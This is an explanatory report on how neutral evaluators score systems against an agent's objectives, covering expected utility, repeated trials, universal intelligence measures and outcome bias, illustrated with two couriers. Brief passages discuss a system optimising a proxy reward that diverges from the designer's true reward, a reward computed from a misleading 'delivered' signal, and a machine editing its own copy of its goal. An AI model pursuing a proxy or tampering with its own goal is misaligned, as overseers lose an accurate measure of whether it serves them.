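# Scoring a System Against an Agent's Objectives: Neutral Evaluators and Averages over Repeated Trials

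## The evaluator, the objectives and the repeated trial

A neutral evaluator is an outside judge that measures how well a system serves somebody's objectives. The judge compares a record of what happened while the system acted with a statement of the objectives, and gives the system a score. Where chance affects the result, the judge runs the system many times and averages the scores. Firms do something similar when they grade suppliers, as do laboratories when they test robots. The formal version draws on decision theory, which since the work of Frank Ramsey in 1931 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1947 has described a rational chooser as one that maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Researchers in artificial intelligence developed the idea further in the 1990s because they needed a definition of success for machines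 that might be unable to judge their own performance.

### Agent, system and evaluator

The *agent* is the person, group or machine whose objectives set the standard. The *system* is whatever acts and receives a score. If a shopkeeper hires a consultant to compare couriers for her parcels, the shopkeeper is the agent, each courier is a system, and the consultant can serve as the evaluator. One party may hold two of the roles. For example, a shopkeeper who delivers her own parcels is both the agent and the system. Most of the AI literature uses "agent" for the thing that acts, which this report calls the system.

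A neutral evaluator applies the agent's objectives whatever it thinks of them. The consultant may find the shopkeeper's fuss about early delivery absurd and care a good deal about fuel. The courier may prefer the road with the better view. None of this affects the score unless the shopkeeper cares about it too. Lionel Robbins claimed a similar detachment for economics in 1935, when he wrote, "The ends may be noble or they may be base" (reprinted in DBx, 2023, *quotation of the day 4294*). Neutrality is narrower than fairness, because the consultant does not balance the shopkeeper's interests against those of other drivers. The consultant can also give a smuggler's courier a high score without approving of smuggling.

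In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) propose that outside observers establish and apply the measure of a system's success. They reject asking the system how it did because some systems could not answer and others would delude themselves, as people do when they decide after a failure that they never wanted the prize. A later edition of the chapter, also titled *Intelligent Agents*, adds that a system judged by its own opinion could achieve perfection simply by believing that it had.

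Those observers, however, write the standard themselves. Each is both agent and evaluator, which suits an engineer who builds a machine for her own purposes. A neutral evaluator works from someone else's standard, and so can misapply it or start from a wrong statement of it. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) divides the roles differently. Its autonomous machines, including a simulated delivery robot, estimate their own competence against standards that an external evaluator specifies. Because the machine does the measuring, an error in its model of the world can distort its estimate of its own competence.

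### States, policies and trials

A *state* is a description of the world at one moment, in as much detail as the objectives require. For a delivery, it might include the time, the van's position, the traffic, and whether the parcel has arrived. The *environment* is everything that, together with the system's actions, determines the next state. The system usually observes only part of the state, and its *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action from what it has observed so far. The *state sequence* is the ordered record of the states that occur when the policy runs in the environment.

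In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, put these pieces into symbols. Write $x_t$ for the state at step $t$, $o_t$ for what the system observes, $a_t$ for its action and $\pi$ for its policy (they write $f$, and call it the agent function). Then

$$o_t = f_p(x_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_0, \dots, o_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = f_e(a_t, x_t).$$

The function $f_p$ filters the state down to an observation, and the policy turns the observations so far into an action. The environment's transition function, $f_e$, then turns the action and the current state into the next state. Repeating these steps from a starting state $x_0$ produces a state sequence $h = (x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots)$.

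The objectives enter as a function on whole sequences:

$$U : \mathbf{X}^{\mathbf{T}} \to \mathbb{R},$$

where $\mathbf{X}^{\mathbf{T}}$ is the set of all possible state sequences and $\mathbb{R}$ the real numbers. Russell and Subramanian describe this utility function as "external to the agent and its environment", and their "agent" is the system. It defines the problem that the system's designer has to solve. A system's value in a fixed environment is then just $U$ of the sequence that it brings about.

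The function takes the whole sequence because many objectives concern more than its final state. A thermostat that must hold a room between 20 and 22 degrees can fail at three in the afternoon and have the room back at 21 by midnight. Goodwin (1993) gives this example in *Formalizing Properties of Agents*, which defines success on the same kind of record and calls it a chronicle. The length of the record also matters. Russell and Norvig point out that if an observer measures cleaning machines only by their first hour, one that starts fast and then idles scores higher than one that works steadily all day. An agent who cares only about the final state can still use $U$, which then gives the same score to any two sequences that end in the same state.

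$U$ depends on what the system believes or intends only so far as this shows in the states. Goodwin accepted this limitation. On his definitions, "go outside and see if it is raining" is not a proper task, because an observer who watches the machine get wet still cannot tell whether it has noticed the rain. He rewrote the task so that the machine must open an umbrella if it rains, which anyone can check.

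The loop above contains no chance, and real deliveries do. Goodwin's way of adding it is to imagine an oracle that writes down, before anything happens, how every future coin will fall. The list becomes part of the starting state, in a place where no system can read it. Each run is now deterministic, and all the uncertainty lies in which starting state comes up. The construction looks artificial, but it lets an evaluator compare two systems under identical luck. (Russell and Subramanian keep the environments deterministic and put probabilities on a set of them.)

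A *trial* is one run of the system from a specified start. With $n$ trials and sequences $h_1, \dots, h_n$, the evaluator can report the average score

$$\bar{U}_n = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} U(h_i),$$

which estimates the expected score, the mean of $U$ over all the sequences that the policy might produce, each weighted by its probability. The average score is a fact about the trials that took place; the expected score is a property of the policy and the environment together.

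Some tasks consist of repeated trials. Russell and Subramanian's example is a machine that sorts mail. Each letter begins a new episode, in which the sorter sends the letter to a bin and the feeder then supplies another, drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The utility of a day's work is the sum over letters, so a sorter with higher expected utility on a single letter also has higher expected utility for the day. This inference depends on each letter starting a new episode. If a misrouted letter jammed the feeder for the rest of the morning, the letters would no longer be separate decision problems.

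Current AI testing uses much the same vocabulary. In a January 2026 engineering guide, Anthropic, an AI company, calls each attempt at a task a trial and the scoring logic a grader. It runs several trials because outputs vary. It also distinguishes the transcript of a trial from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking program may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists.

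*RDA* (2026), which describes a program that designs training rewards for machines, contains a fuller example of the device. GPT-4.1, an AI model that reads both images and text, watches videos of a trained machine and rates from 1 to 5 how well the behaviour matches the written instruction. For each task, the paper reports the mean of 60 ratings, which come from three separately trained policies, five videos of each policy, and four ratings of each video. The 60 ratings therefore cover only 15 separate runs. Rating a video four times evens out the judge's inconsistency, but not the luck in the run itself. The paper uses GPT-4.1 instead of the newer GPT-5 to reduce possible bias between the model that generates the rewards and the model that evaluates the results. Since OpenAI makes both, some shared bias could well remain.

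### Score, reward signal and internal goal

The evaluator uses $U$ to score the system, and the system does not need to receive that score. $U$ therefore differs from a reward in reinforcement learning, the method of training a machine by trial and error, where the system receives rewards as numbers while it acts and adjusts its policy to collect more of them.

Designers have good reason to make the reward differ from the objective. The objective in a game may be to win, but an agent learns slowly from a reward that arrives only at the end. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes the usual remedy, in which an expert replaces the original reward with a more informative one that guides the agent along the way. Similarly, a novice courier might earn a point for every correct turn. The points could speed up his training, but the shopkeeper couldn't tell from them whether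 the parcel arrived.

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) uses separate symbols for the reward function that trains a system and the function that evaluates it. A learning algorithm trains a system on a reward function $r$, and a fitness function $F$ then grades the trained system, serving as the evaluator. The designer tries to find the $r$ that produces the system with the best score on $F$, and keeps or discards each $r$ according to that score.

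The agent's objectives and the system's objectives play different roles, though they may have the same mathematical form. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the "true reward" and the "proxy reward" are both functions from outcomes to numbers. The true reward expresses the designer's preferences, which the system does not know. The system optimises the proxy reward, which at best approximates the true one. An evaluator who graded with the proxy would measure how well the system had learned to optimise it, but the agent wants to know how well the system serves her.

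Some theorists use "reward" more loosely, which blurs its contrast with a score. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) defines reward as a function of the system's history of actions and observations that expresses preferences, whereas the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto treats it as a designated signal from the environment. The 2021 definition is closer to a score because it requires no such signal, but the reward still depends on what the system observed. If a courier's handset shows "delivered" while the parcel lies in a ditch, a reward computed from the handset is high even though a score computed from the states is low.

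*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines the hypothesis that some reward exists whose accumulated total ranks policies exactly as the designer does. The designer has a stream of observations distinct from the learner's, and preferences over the histories in that stream. Where the hypothesis holds, the training signal and the standard used for scoring would rank policies the same way, but they would still be separate, and somebody would have to find the right signal.

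A goal that the system represents internally is different again. Russell and Subramanian note that a system can contain an explicit copy of the utility function but does not have to. Russell and Norvig give the example of a calculator's square-root key. An observer can check its answers to fifteen decimal places, even though the program contains no statement of its purpose. A copy can also be wrong or change. Goodwin describes machines that plan using a model of the task in their own memory. He observes that such a machine can modify the model, and then restricts his definitions to machines that do not. An outside evaluator does not need this restriction, because editing the copy in the machine's memory does not affect the $U$ that the evaluator applies.

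### The shopkeeper and the two couriers

Suppose the shopkeeper assigns a value of 10 to a parcel that arrives by noon, 7 to one that arrives by evening, and 0 to one that does not arrive that day. These numbers are her objectives, which assign a score to every possible delivery day. Courier A takes the motorway, which traffic blocks on 20% of days. A delivers by noon when the motorway is clear and does not deliver that day when it is blocked. Courier B takes side roads and always arrives in the evening. Neither courier can tell in the morning whether the motorway will be blocked.

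| | Clear day (probability 0.8) | Jammed day (probability 0.2) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier A, motorway | noon: 10 | not that day: 0 | 8 |
| Courier B, side roads | evening: 7 | evening: 7 | 7 |

A's expected score is $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$. B always scores 7. If both couriers go out on the same day, A beats B by 3 when the road is clear and loses by 7 when it is not, so A's average advantage is 1 per day.

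If the evaluator runs a single one-day trial and the day is a jammed one, A scores 0 and B scores 7, so the evaluator ranks B first. Both scores are correct and follow the shopkeeper's objectives exactly, but the ranking is the reverse of the one by expected score. This will happen in one in five single-day trials.

The result also depends on how often jams occur and how much the shopkeeper values each delivery time, not only on how the couriers drive. If jams came on 40% of days, A's expected score would drop to 6, below B's. If the shopkeeper valued an evening delivery at 9, she would still prefer noon to evening and evening to nothing, but B would lead by 9 to 8. The evaluator therefore needs the numerical value she gives each outcome, not just her order of preference.

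Even when all the figures are settled, people disagree about what the evaluator should score. On the average-outcome view, a system is as good as its expected score, so A is the better courier by 8 to 7. Those who score decision quality judge the choice of road by what the courier could know that morning, and do not mark A down for a jam nobody could foresee. Others consider the spread of scores and the worst trials, and think a shopkeeper may sensibly prefer a certain 7 to an arrangement that leaves customers with nothing one day in five. Still others want evidence beyond the states, including how the system went about its work. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark built on recorded runs of AI systems operating computers, similarly rates even successful runs on whether every action served the user's intent.

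## The case for scoring by average outcome

On the average-outcome view, a system is as good as the state sequences it tends to produce. The shopkeeper hires Courier A for many days and cannot choose which of them will have a clear motorway. Each kind of day has some probability, so A's score is the mean of $U$ over those days. His skill, his reasons and his luck on any one morning affect the score only through the sequences they lead to.

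### From one sequence to an expected value

Russell and Subramanian reach the expected score in two steps. In a deterministic environment $E$, a policy $\pi$ can produce only one state sequence. They call that sequence $\textit{effects}(\pi, E)$, and the value of the policy in that environment is the utility of the sequence:

$$V(\pi, E) = U(\textit{effects}(\pi, E)).$$

No probability appears yet. It comes in when the designer does not know which environment the system will meet, but has a set $\mathbf{E}$ of possible ones and a probability $p(E)$ for each. The value is then the expectation:

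$$V(\pi, \mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, V(\pi, E).$$

The shopkeeper's case has two environments, which differ only in whether the motorway is blocked. Courier A's values in them are 10 and 0, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, so its average is 8, as in the earlier table.

One of their examples shows that the formula ignores how much outcomes vary around the average. A machine must act before a deadline, which is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. It has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and find actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. At the deadline it takes the best action found so far. Each possible deadline counts as a separate environment. If the machine runs all three procedures in that order, it has nothing ready with probability 0.2, an action worth 0.2 with probability 0.5, and an action worth 0.5 with probability 0.3. Its expected score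 is 0.25. A machine that runs only the 5-second procedure gets 0.5 half the time and nothing otherwise, which also averages 0.25. The second machine fails far more often, but the average-outcome view rates the two as equally good.

### Three sources of variation

Putting all the randomness into $p(E)$ keeps the algebra short, but it merges kinds of variation that an evaluator may need to treat separately. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which proposes a definition of intelligence for any machine, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter separate randomness in the system's actions from randomness in the environment's responses. They give the example of a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for a correct guess.

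With fair coins, a player who always guesses 1 wins half the rounds. The player's behaviour never changes, so all the variation in winnings comes from the environment. A player who picks one of the three guesses at random wins a third of the rounds, and some of the variation now comes from the system. If the coins are biased and each lands heads 90% of the time, always guessing 1 wins only 18% of rounds, while always guessing 2 wins 81%, up from 25% with fair coins. The choice of environment, here the pair of coins, is therefore a third source of variation.

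Write $\mu$ for an environment that may contain chance, and $P(h \mid \pi, \mu)$ for the probability that policy and environment together produce the sequence $h$. The expected score is then

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} p(\mu) \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\, U(h).$$

The inner sum averages over the coin tosses and any randomness in the player, and the outer sum averages over the pairs of coins. If the fair and biased pairs are equally likely, always guessing 1 has an expected score of 0.34 per round and always guessing 2 has 0.53. An evaluator who ran a million rounds with only the fair pair would confidently rank always guessing 1 higher, because repetition in one environment estimates only the inner sum for that environment.

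### What the law of large numbers requires

The link between the trials an evaluator runs and the expected score is the law of large numbers. Jacob Bernoulli proved the earliest version, in a book that appeared in 1713. Suppose that the scores $U(h_1), U(h_2), \dots$ are independent draws from one distribution with a finite mean $V(\pi)$. Then for every margin $\varepsilon > 0$, however small,

$$\Pr\left(\left|\bar{U}_n - V(\pi)\right| > \varepsilon\right) \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

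With enough trials, the average score will almost certainly lie as close to the expected score as anyone likes. (How close it lies after fifty trials is a matter of the standard error.)

These conditions can easily fail. All the scores must come from the same distribution, so the policy has to stay the same, but a courier who learns the side streets will follow a different policy by the tenth week. The evaluator can count a system's whole period of learning as one long trial, or reset the system before each trial. Resetting is possible only for programs, not people. The trials need not be fully independent, as long as the influence of each one on later ones dies away. The mean must also be finite. In the St Petersburg game, a player wins $2^k$ dollars if the first head comes on toss $k$, so each possible value of $k$ adds one dollar to the expected winnings and the total is infinite. The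 average over repeated plays never converges. The shopkeeper's scores lie between 0 and 10, so their mean is finite.

### Why the mean

An evaluator could summarise the same trials by their median, their best or their worst. The median is a poor guide to what the shopkeeper gets. Courier A's median score is 10, and it would still be 10 if she lost the shop every time he failed to deliver a parcel. Medians also do not add up over time, so although A's median day scores 10, his median month of thirty days scores 240 rather than 300. Expected scores do add up, so the mean is the natural summary for an agent whose objectives are a running total.

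Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave a stronger argument, which needs neither running totals nor repetition. They considered a chooser who compares lotteries, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and they showed that a few conditions on her preferences commit her to ranking lotteries by a mean. In the usual modern statement there are four:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
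- *Transitivity*: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z.
- *Continuity*: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good to her as Y.
- *Independence*: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the rest of the lottery is the same.

The courier example shows how the proof works. The shopkeeper's best outcome is delivery at noon, and her worst is no delivery. By continuity, there is some probability $q$ at which she is indifferent between a sure evening delivery and a gamble that gives noon with probability $q$ and no delivery otherwise. Suppose $q$ is 0.7. By independence, replacing an evening delivery with that gamble in any lottery doesn't change how much she likes the lottery. Courier B, who always arrives in the evening, is therefore as good to her as a 0.7 chance of noon. Courier A delivers at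 noon with probability 0.8 and otherwise not at all. She prefers A because a larger chance of the best outcome is better. The same substitution reduces any lottery to a single chance of the best outcome, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility on a scale from 0 to 1.

To the shopkeeper, a courier is such a lottery over days. An evaluator who applies her objectives should therefore rank couriers as she would rank the lotteries, by expected score. This holds even if she only ever sends one parcel. Her scores already reflect her caution, since a shopkeeper who dreads a missed delivery will require a higher $q$ before she gives up a sure evening. Critics dispute the independence condition most, mainly because of attitudes to risk.

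Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they are at a roulette table, but the shopkeeper has no given probability for tomorrow's traffic. Leonard Savage addressed this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He started from preferences among acts, where an act assigns a consequence to every way the world might be. His best-known condition is the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same consequences whenever some event occurs, the choice between them should depend only on their consequences when it does not occur. From this and several other conditions, he derived both a utility function and a set of probabilities, and showed that a person who meets the conditions chooses as if she maximised expected utility. The probabilities are her own degrees of belief, and in principle an evaluator can infer them from her bets. If she is indifferent between winning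 a prize when the road is jammed and winning it when a ball drawn at random from an urn is black, and 20 of the urn's 100 balls are black, her probability of a jam is 0.2.

Abraham Wald, a statistician, came to the mean by way of losses in the 1930s and 1940s. He wanted to compare rules for acting on data when the true state of nature $\theta$ is unknown. A rule $\delta$ turns the data $X$ into an action, and the action brings a loss $L$. His risk function is the expected loss

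$$R(\theta, \delta) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[L(\theta, \delta(X))\right].$$

This is the earlier inner sum if $\theta$ is the environment, $\delta$ is the policy and the loss is a score with its sign reversed. Wald averaged over random variation in the data but kept a separate risk for each $\theta$. He studied rules that minimise a weighted average of these risks and rules that minimise the largest of them. His work therefore supports averaging within an environment more strongly than averaging across environments.

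### Why a ranking of outcomes is not enough

The number $q$ also shows why the evaluator needs more than the shopkeeper's order of preference. On a scale where a noon delivery is worth 10 and no delivery is worth 0, a guaranteed evening delivery is worth $10q$. A $q$ of 0.7 gives the original 7, and a $q$ of 0.9 gives the 9 that put B ahead in the earlier example. B comes out ahead whenever the evening delivery is worth more than 8, and nobody can tell from her order of preference whether it is.

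Averaging requires a cardinal scale, on which the ratios between differences carry meaning. Adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by a positive number, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, never changes which average is higher. Other changes can, even if they preserve the order of the scores. For example, taking the square root of each score turns 0, 7 and 10 into 0, 2.65 and 3.16. A's average is then 2.53 and B's is 2.65, so B now has the higher average instead of A.

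A ranking is enough when one courier does at least as well as another on every kind of day and better on some. Suppose a third courier takes the motorway but turns off on jammed days and arrives in the evening. He does as well as A on clear days and better on jammed ones. His expected score is higher than A's whatever number she gives to an evening arrival, so the evaluator can say he does better without asking her about gambles.

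### The widest average

Legg and Hutter took averaging about as far as it can go. They started from the informal definition that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where "agent" means the system. They included every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Each environment sends the system observations and rewards, and the system's value in environment $\mu$, written $V^\pi_\mu$, is its expected total reward.

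Scoring a system by its total reward over an unlimited future requires deciding how much early reward should count. For example, one system might quickly learn to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while another averages 0.2 for 80 cycles as it explores and then earns 1.0 in each. The explorer's total overtakes the other's only after cycle 640, so which system is better depends on the horizon, the number of cycles counted. One solution is to admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then determines how early and late rewards compare, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose a horizon.

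Since there are infinitely many environments, they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter weight each one by its simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on some chosen computer, the reference machine, and each extra bit halves the weight. The *universal intelligence* of a policy is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^\pi_\mu .$$

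They justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. A test that weights simple environments heavily will, on average, reward systems that reason this way.

The measure ranks some familiar machines sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, gets a very low score because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and it can do nothing in the others. A simple program that records which actions have led to reward scores higher. AIXI, an ideal system that plans against every computable environment at once, scores highest. No computer could run AIXI or calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly.

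*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restates the measure for any class of environments and any set of weights. This is the same sum, $\sum p(E)V(\pi,E)$, with a particular choice of $p$. But each environment has its own rewards, instead of all of them using one person's objectives as in the shopkeeper example, so $\Upsilon$ averages over objectives as well as circumstances. A high score is evidence that a system could serve many objectives, but it doesn't show how well the system would serve those of any one person.

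### Two prototype tests from 2011

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the definition into a test that a computer could run. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and used each program as an environment. Each extra bit halves a program's chance of being sampled, so the sampling supplies the weights, and the estimate is a plain average of the total reward from one trial per program. A random bit in each program determines whether the sign of its rewards is reversed, so a system that acts at random has an expected score of zero. They also added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that the environments could involve chance. Because there is no general way to determine whether a program will stop, they discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. The test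 therefore averages over a somewhat different set of environments from the one in the formula.

Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, a master's thesis, used more structured environments. The system moves among a few connected cells, where an object called Good leaves positive rewards and one called Evil leaves negative ones. Both repeat a fixed pattern of moves. Rewards run from −1 to 1. In one environment with eight cells, he ran four systems for 10,000 interactions each:

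| System | How it moves | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random | picks any available move | about 0 |
| Simple follower | goes to Good's present cell if it can reach it | about 0.5 |
| Q-learning | learns from rewards which move pays best in each situation | about 0.625 |
| Oracle | knows where Good and Evil will go next | about 0.83 |

This is the order one would hope to see from a working test. However, Insa Cabrera warned against drawing any reliable conclusion from a single environment. The 10,000 interactions also belong to one continuous run in which Q-learning was still improving, so they are not 10,000 separate trials. He then averaged results across 300 random environments with three, six or nine cells. Q-learning again overtook the follower, but slowly, and its rewards fell as the environments became more complex. The other three systems' rewards hardly changed. The comparison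 probably overstates Q-learning's relative performance, because he had tuned its two settings by trying 400 combinations on environments of the same types.

He then gave a shorter version of the test to 20 students and staff from a university department, and had Q-learning, a basic learning algorithm, play the same exercises. The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most participants said it took them until about halfway through to understand how the exercises worked. Insa Cabrera suspected that the similar scores reflected the distribution of environments rather than equal intelligence. Weighting environments by simplicity almost excludes those where it helps to cooperate with others or carry knowledge from one problem to the next, which people are good at.

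### Who sets the weights

His suspicion raises the most serious objection to averaging across environments. If the ranking depends on $p(E)$, whoever chooses $p(E)$ can determine which system ranks first. Legg and Hutter admitted that the relative scores of two systems can change with the reference machine, though they expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly capable systems. Changing the machine alters each environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which is harmless for many purposes. But an environment's weight depends exponentially on its complexity, so a shift of 100 bits can change the weight by a factor of about $10^{30}$.

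Later work made the objection precise. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that, for any environment and any margin, some reference machine makes a system's value in that environment determine its total score to within that margin. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that, depending on the weights, any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum and AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Their construction uses an environment that behaves normally while the system follows a favoured policy, but never gives any reward after the first departure from it. If that environment has enough weight, following the policy is the best course, however foolish the policy is. Hutter, who had helped devise the measure, thus showed with Leike that its scores are entirely relative to the reference machine.

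Even a natural-looking machine weights environments unevenly. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments with a complexity of 100 or less determine the score almost completely, although almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the definition.

These results are strong objections to a measure meant to hold for everyone. They are much weaker against a score for one particular agent, because her circumstances determine the weights. The motorway jams on 20% of days, so a jam gets a weight of 20%, whether or not that frequency is simple to describe. Legg and Veness considered a similar approach for their own test, using a reference machine built to resemble the real world so that each challenge would occur as often as it does in reality. They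 set the idea aside because such a machine would be far harder to build. Where nobody has measured the frequencies, the weights can be the agent's own degrees of belief, as in Savage's theory. A neutral evaluator then has no more right to replace them than to replace her 0, 7 and 10.

Doing without weights also has drawbacks. The evaluator could then call one system better only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This test cannot rank A and B, because A beats B on clear days and B beats A on jammed ones. Over all computable environments, it cannot rank any policy above another. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal there, meaning that no other policy beats it in one environment without losing to it in another. Wald had similarly shown that, under fairly general conditions, any statistical rule that no other rule dominates is optimal for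 some set of weights, or is a limit of rules that are. So an evaluator who refuses to state any weights may still recommend a system that is best only under particular ones.

The reply is weaker for an agent who faces something new and has no settled beliefs about it, since her weights may be little more than guesses. But the evaluator can often work out how accurate the guesses need to be. If the probability of a jam is $p$, Courier A's expected score is $10(1-p)$, which exceeds B's 7 whenever $p$ is below 0.3. The shopkeeper therefore only needs to know whether jams happen on fewer than 30% of days.

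## The case for judging the decision instead of its result

An average over many days does not help an evaluator who must judge a single choice. Suppose the couriers receive a traffic forecast before they set out, and one morning it gives a 90% chance of a jam on the motorway. Courier A takes the motorway anyway, finds it clear and delivers by noon. The state sequence scores 10, the maximum under the shopkeeper's objectives. Given the forecast, however, the motorway had an expected score of $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$, while the side roads were certain to score 7. On the decision-quality view, A made a bad choice and scored well by luck.

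### What the chooser could know

This view is a starting point of decision analysis, the applied discipline that helps people choose under uncertainty. Ronald Howard, a Stanford professor, coined the name for methods of engineering good decisions, according to a memorial from the operations research society INFORMS (2026). His textbook with Abbas, *Foundations of Decision Analysis*, teaches students to distinguish a decision from its outcome. The psychologist Ward Edwards called the distinction elementary in 1984, arguing that every real decision is a bet and that its evaluation "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". Antoine Arnauld complained in 1662 that when chance spoils a result, people blame someone who acted as wisely as the circumstances allowed.

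Russell and Norvig make the same point about machines by separating rationality from omniscience. An omniscient system would know how each action will turn out, while a rational one chooses the action with the highest expected score, given what it has observed and already knows. In their example, a man sees a friend across an empty street and starts to cross, and a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner flattens him. He was not irrational to cross. But a system can be irrational for failing to look. Someone who steps into a busy road without checking has not observed the approaching lorry, but checking first would have been the better action.

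To put this in symbols, write $o$ for everything the system has observed when it chooses, and $a$ for its action. The quality of the choice is the expected score given both:

$$Q(o, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(h) \mid o, a\,\right].$$

The shortfall is the distance from the best available action:

$$L(o, a) = \max_{a'} Q(o, a') - Q(o, a).$$

A's shortfall that morning is $7 - 1 = 6$. A courier who makes the best choice has a shortfall of zero, however badly the day goes. The evaluator is still neutral, because $U$ still comes from the shopkeeper. (Newcomb's problem, where somebody has already acted on a prediction of the choice, makes it harder to say what the expectation should be.)

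### Averages over days with the same forecast

Suppose the evaluator has records for 200 days. The forecast was bad on 40 of them, and the motorway jammed on 36 of those. The forecast was good on the other 160, and the motorway jammed on 4 of those. Jams therefore still occur on 20% of days. Courier A always takes the motorway, courier B always takes the side roads, and courier C takes the motorway unless the forecast is bad.

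| Forecast | Days | Jams | A's average | B's average | C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 160 | 4 | 9.75 | 7 | 9.75 |
| Bad | 40 | 36 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| All days | 200 | 40 | 8 | 7 | 9.2 |

A's average over all days is 8, which beats B and doesn't reveal his mistake. His average over the bad-forecast days is 1, which makes the mistake clear. C's 9.2 also shows that a courier could do better, but the evaluator learns this only if the comparison includes a courier like C.

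The two kinds of average are closely related. Since the choice of road does not affect the forecast, the expected score of a policy is the sum of its decision qualities, weighted by how often each observation occurs:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{o} P(o)\, Q(o, \pi(o)).$$

A policy that makes the best choice after every forecast therefore also has the highest expected score. A person who scores outcomes and a person who scores decisions will agree that C has the best policy of the three. They will disagree about A's lucky morning, and only the person who scores decisions can tell A what to change.

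To score decisions, the evaluator needs a record of what the system observed. Another courier, with no access to forecasts, might take the motorway on the same morning and also arrive by noon. For him the motorway would be the right choice, at 8 against 7, although the road, the weather and the delivery time were the same as for A. Adding the forecast to the description of the state would not be enough, because the evaluator must also know whether the courier saw it.

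If he could have checked the forecast and didn't, the evaluator can assess that choice too. Checking would have raised his average from 8 to 9.2 points a day, so not checking was a mistake unless the time and trouble of checking outweighed the 1.2-point gain.

This method gets harder to apply as the evaluator learns more about what the courier observed, because fewer days share the same observations. Forty mornings had a bad forecast, but perhaps only two also had roadworks on the side roads and a football match in town. With enough detail, every morning is unique, and the evaluator has no similar days to average. The evaluator must then calculate $Q$ from a model of the traffic, so any error in the model directly affects the score, which doesn't happen when the score is an average of outcomes.

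### How results sway the judges

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) showed in five experiments that people find it hard to keep results out of their judgement even when they have all the relevant information. In the first, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). They were told to rate the thinking behind each decision. In one case, a 55-year-old man had heart pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died.

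| Operation | Who decided | Mean rating after success | Mean rating after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Heart | patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Liver | physician | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Liver | patient | 1.05 | 0.35 |

Across the seven matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points on average. Each student saw both versions of every case, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the design probably understates the effect. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

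The third experiment used a fair roulette wheel to settle the outcomes, so students had much less reason to suspect that the decision-maker knew more than the description revealed, as they might have with the physician. A man could take \$200 for certain or an 80% chance of \$300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students gave his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Across all such pairs, the average difference was 9.91 points. Students also rated a choice about 5 points higher when the rejected gamble would have done badly.

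In the fifth experiment, students showed the bias even when the evidence pointed the other way. Each of 111 students in a class on decision making imagined a classmate who bet on their behalf by choosing a deck of cards. A red card won \$20 for both of them. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the proportion in the other. In two of the four conditions, the classmate tried the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching made sense after a loss, because a black card suggests that the deck has fewer reds, and made less sense after a win. Yet when the classmate won both times, 13 students became more willing to let him or her decide again and 1 became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

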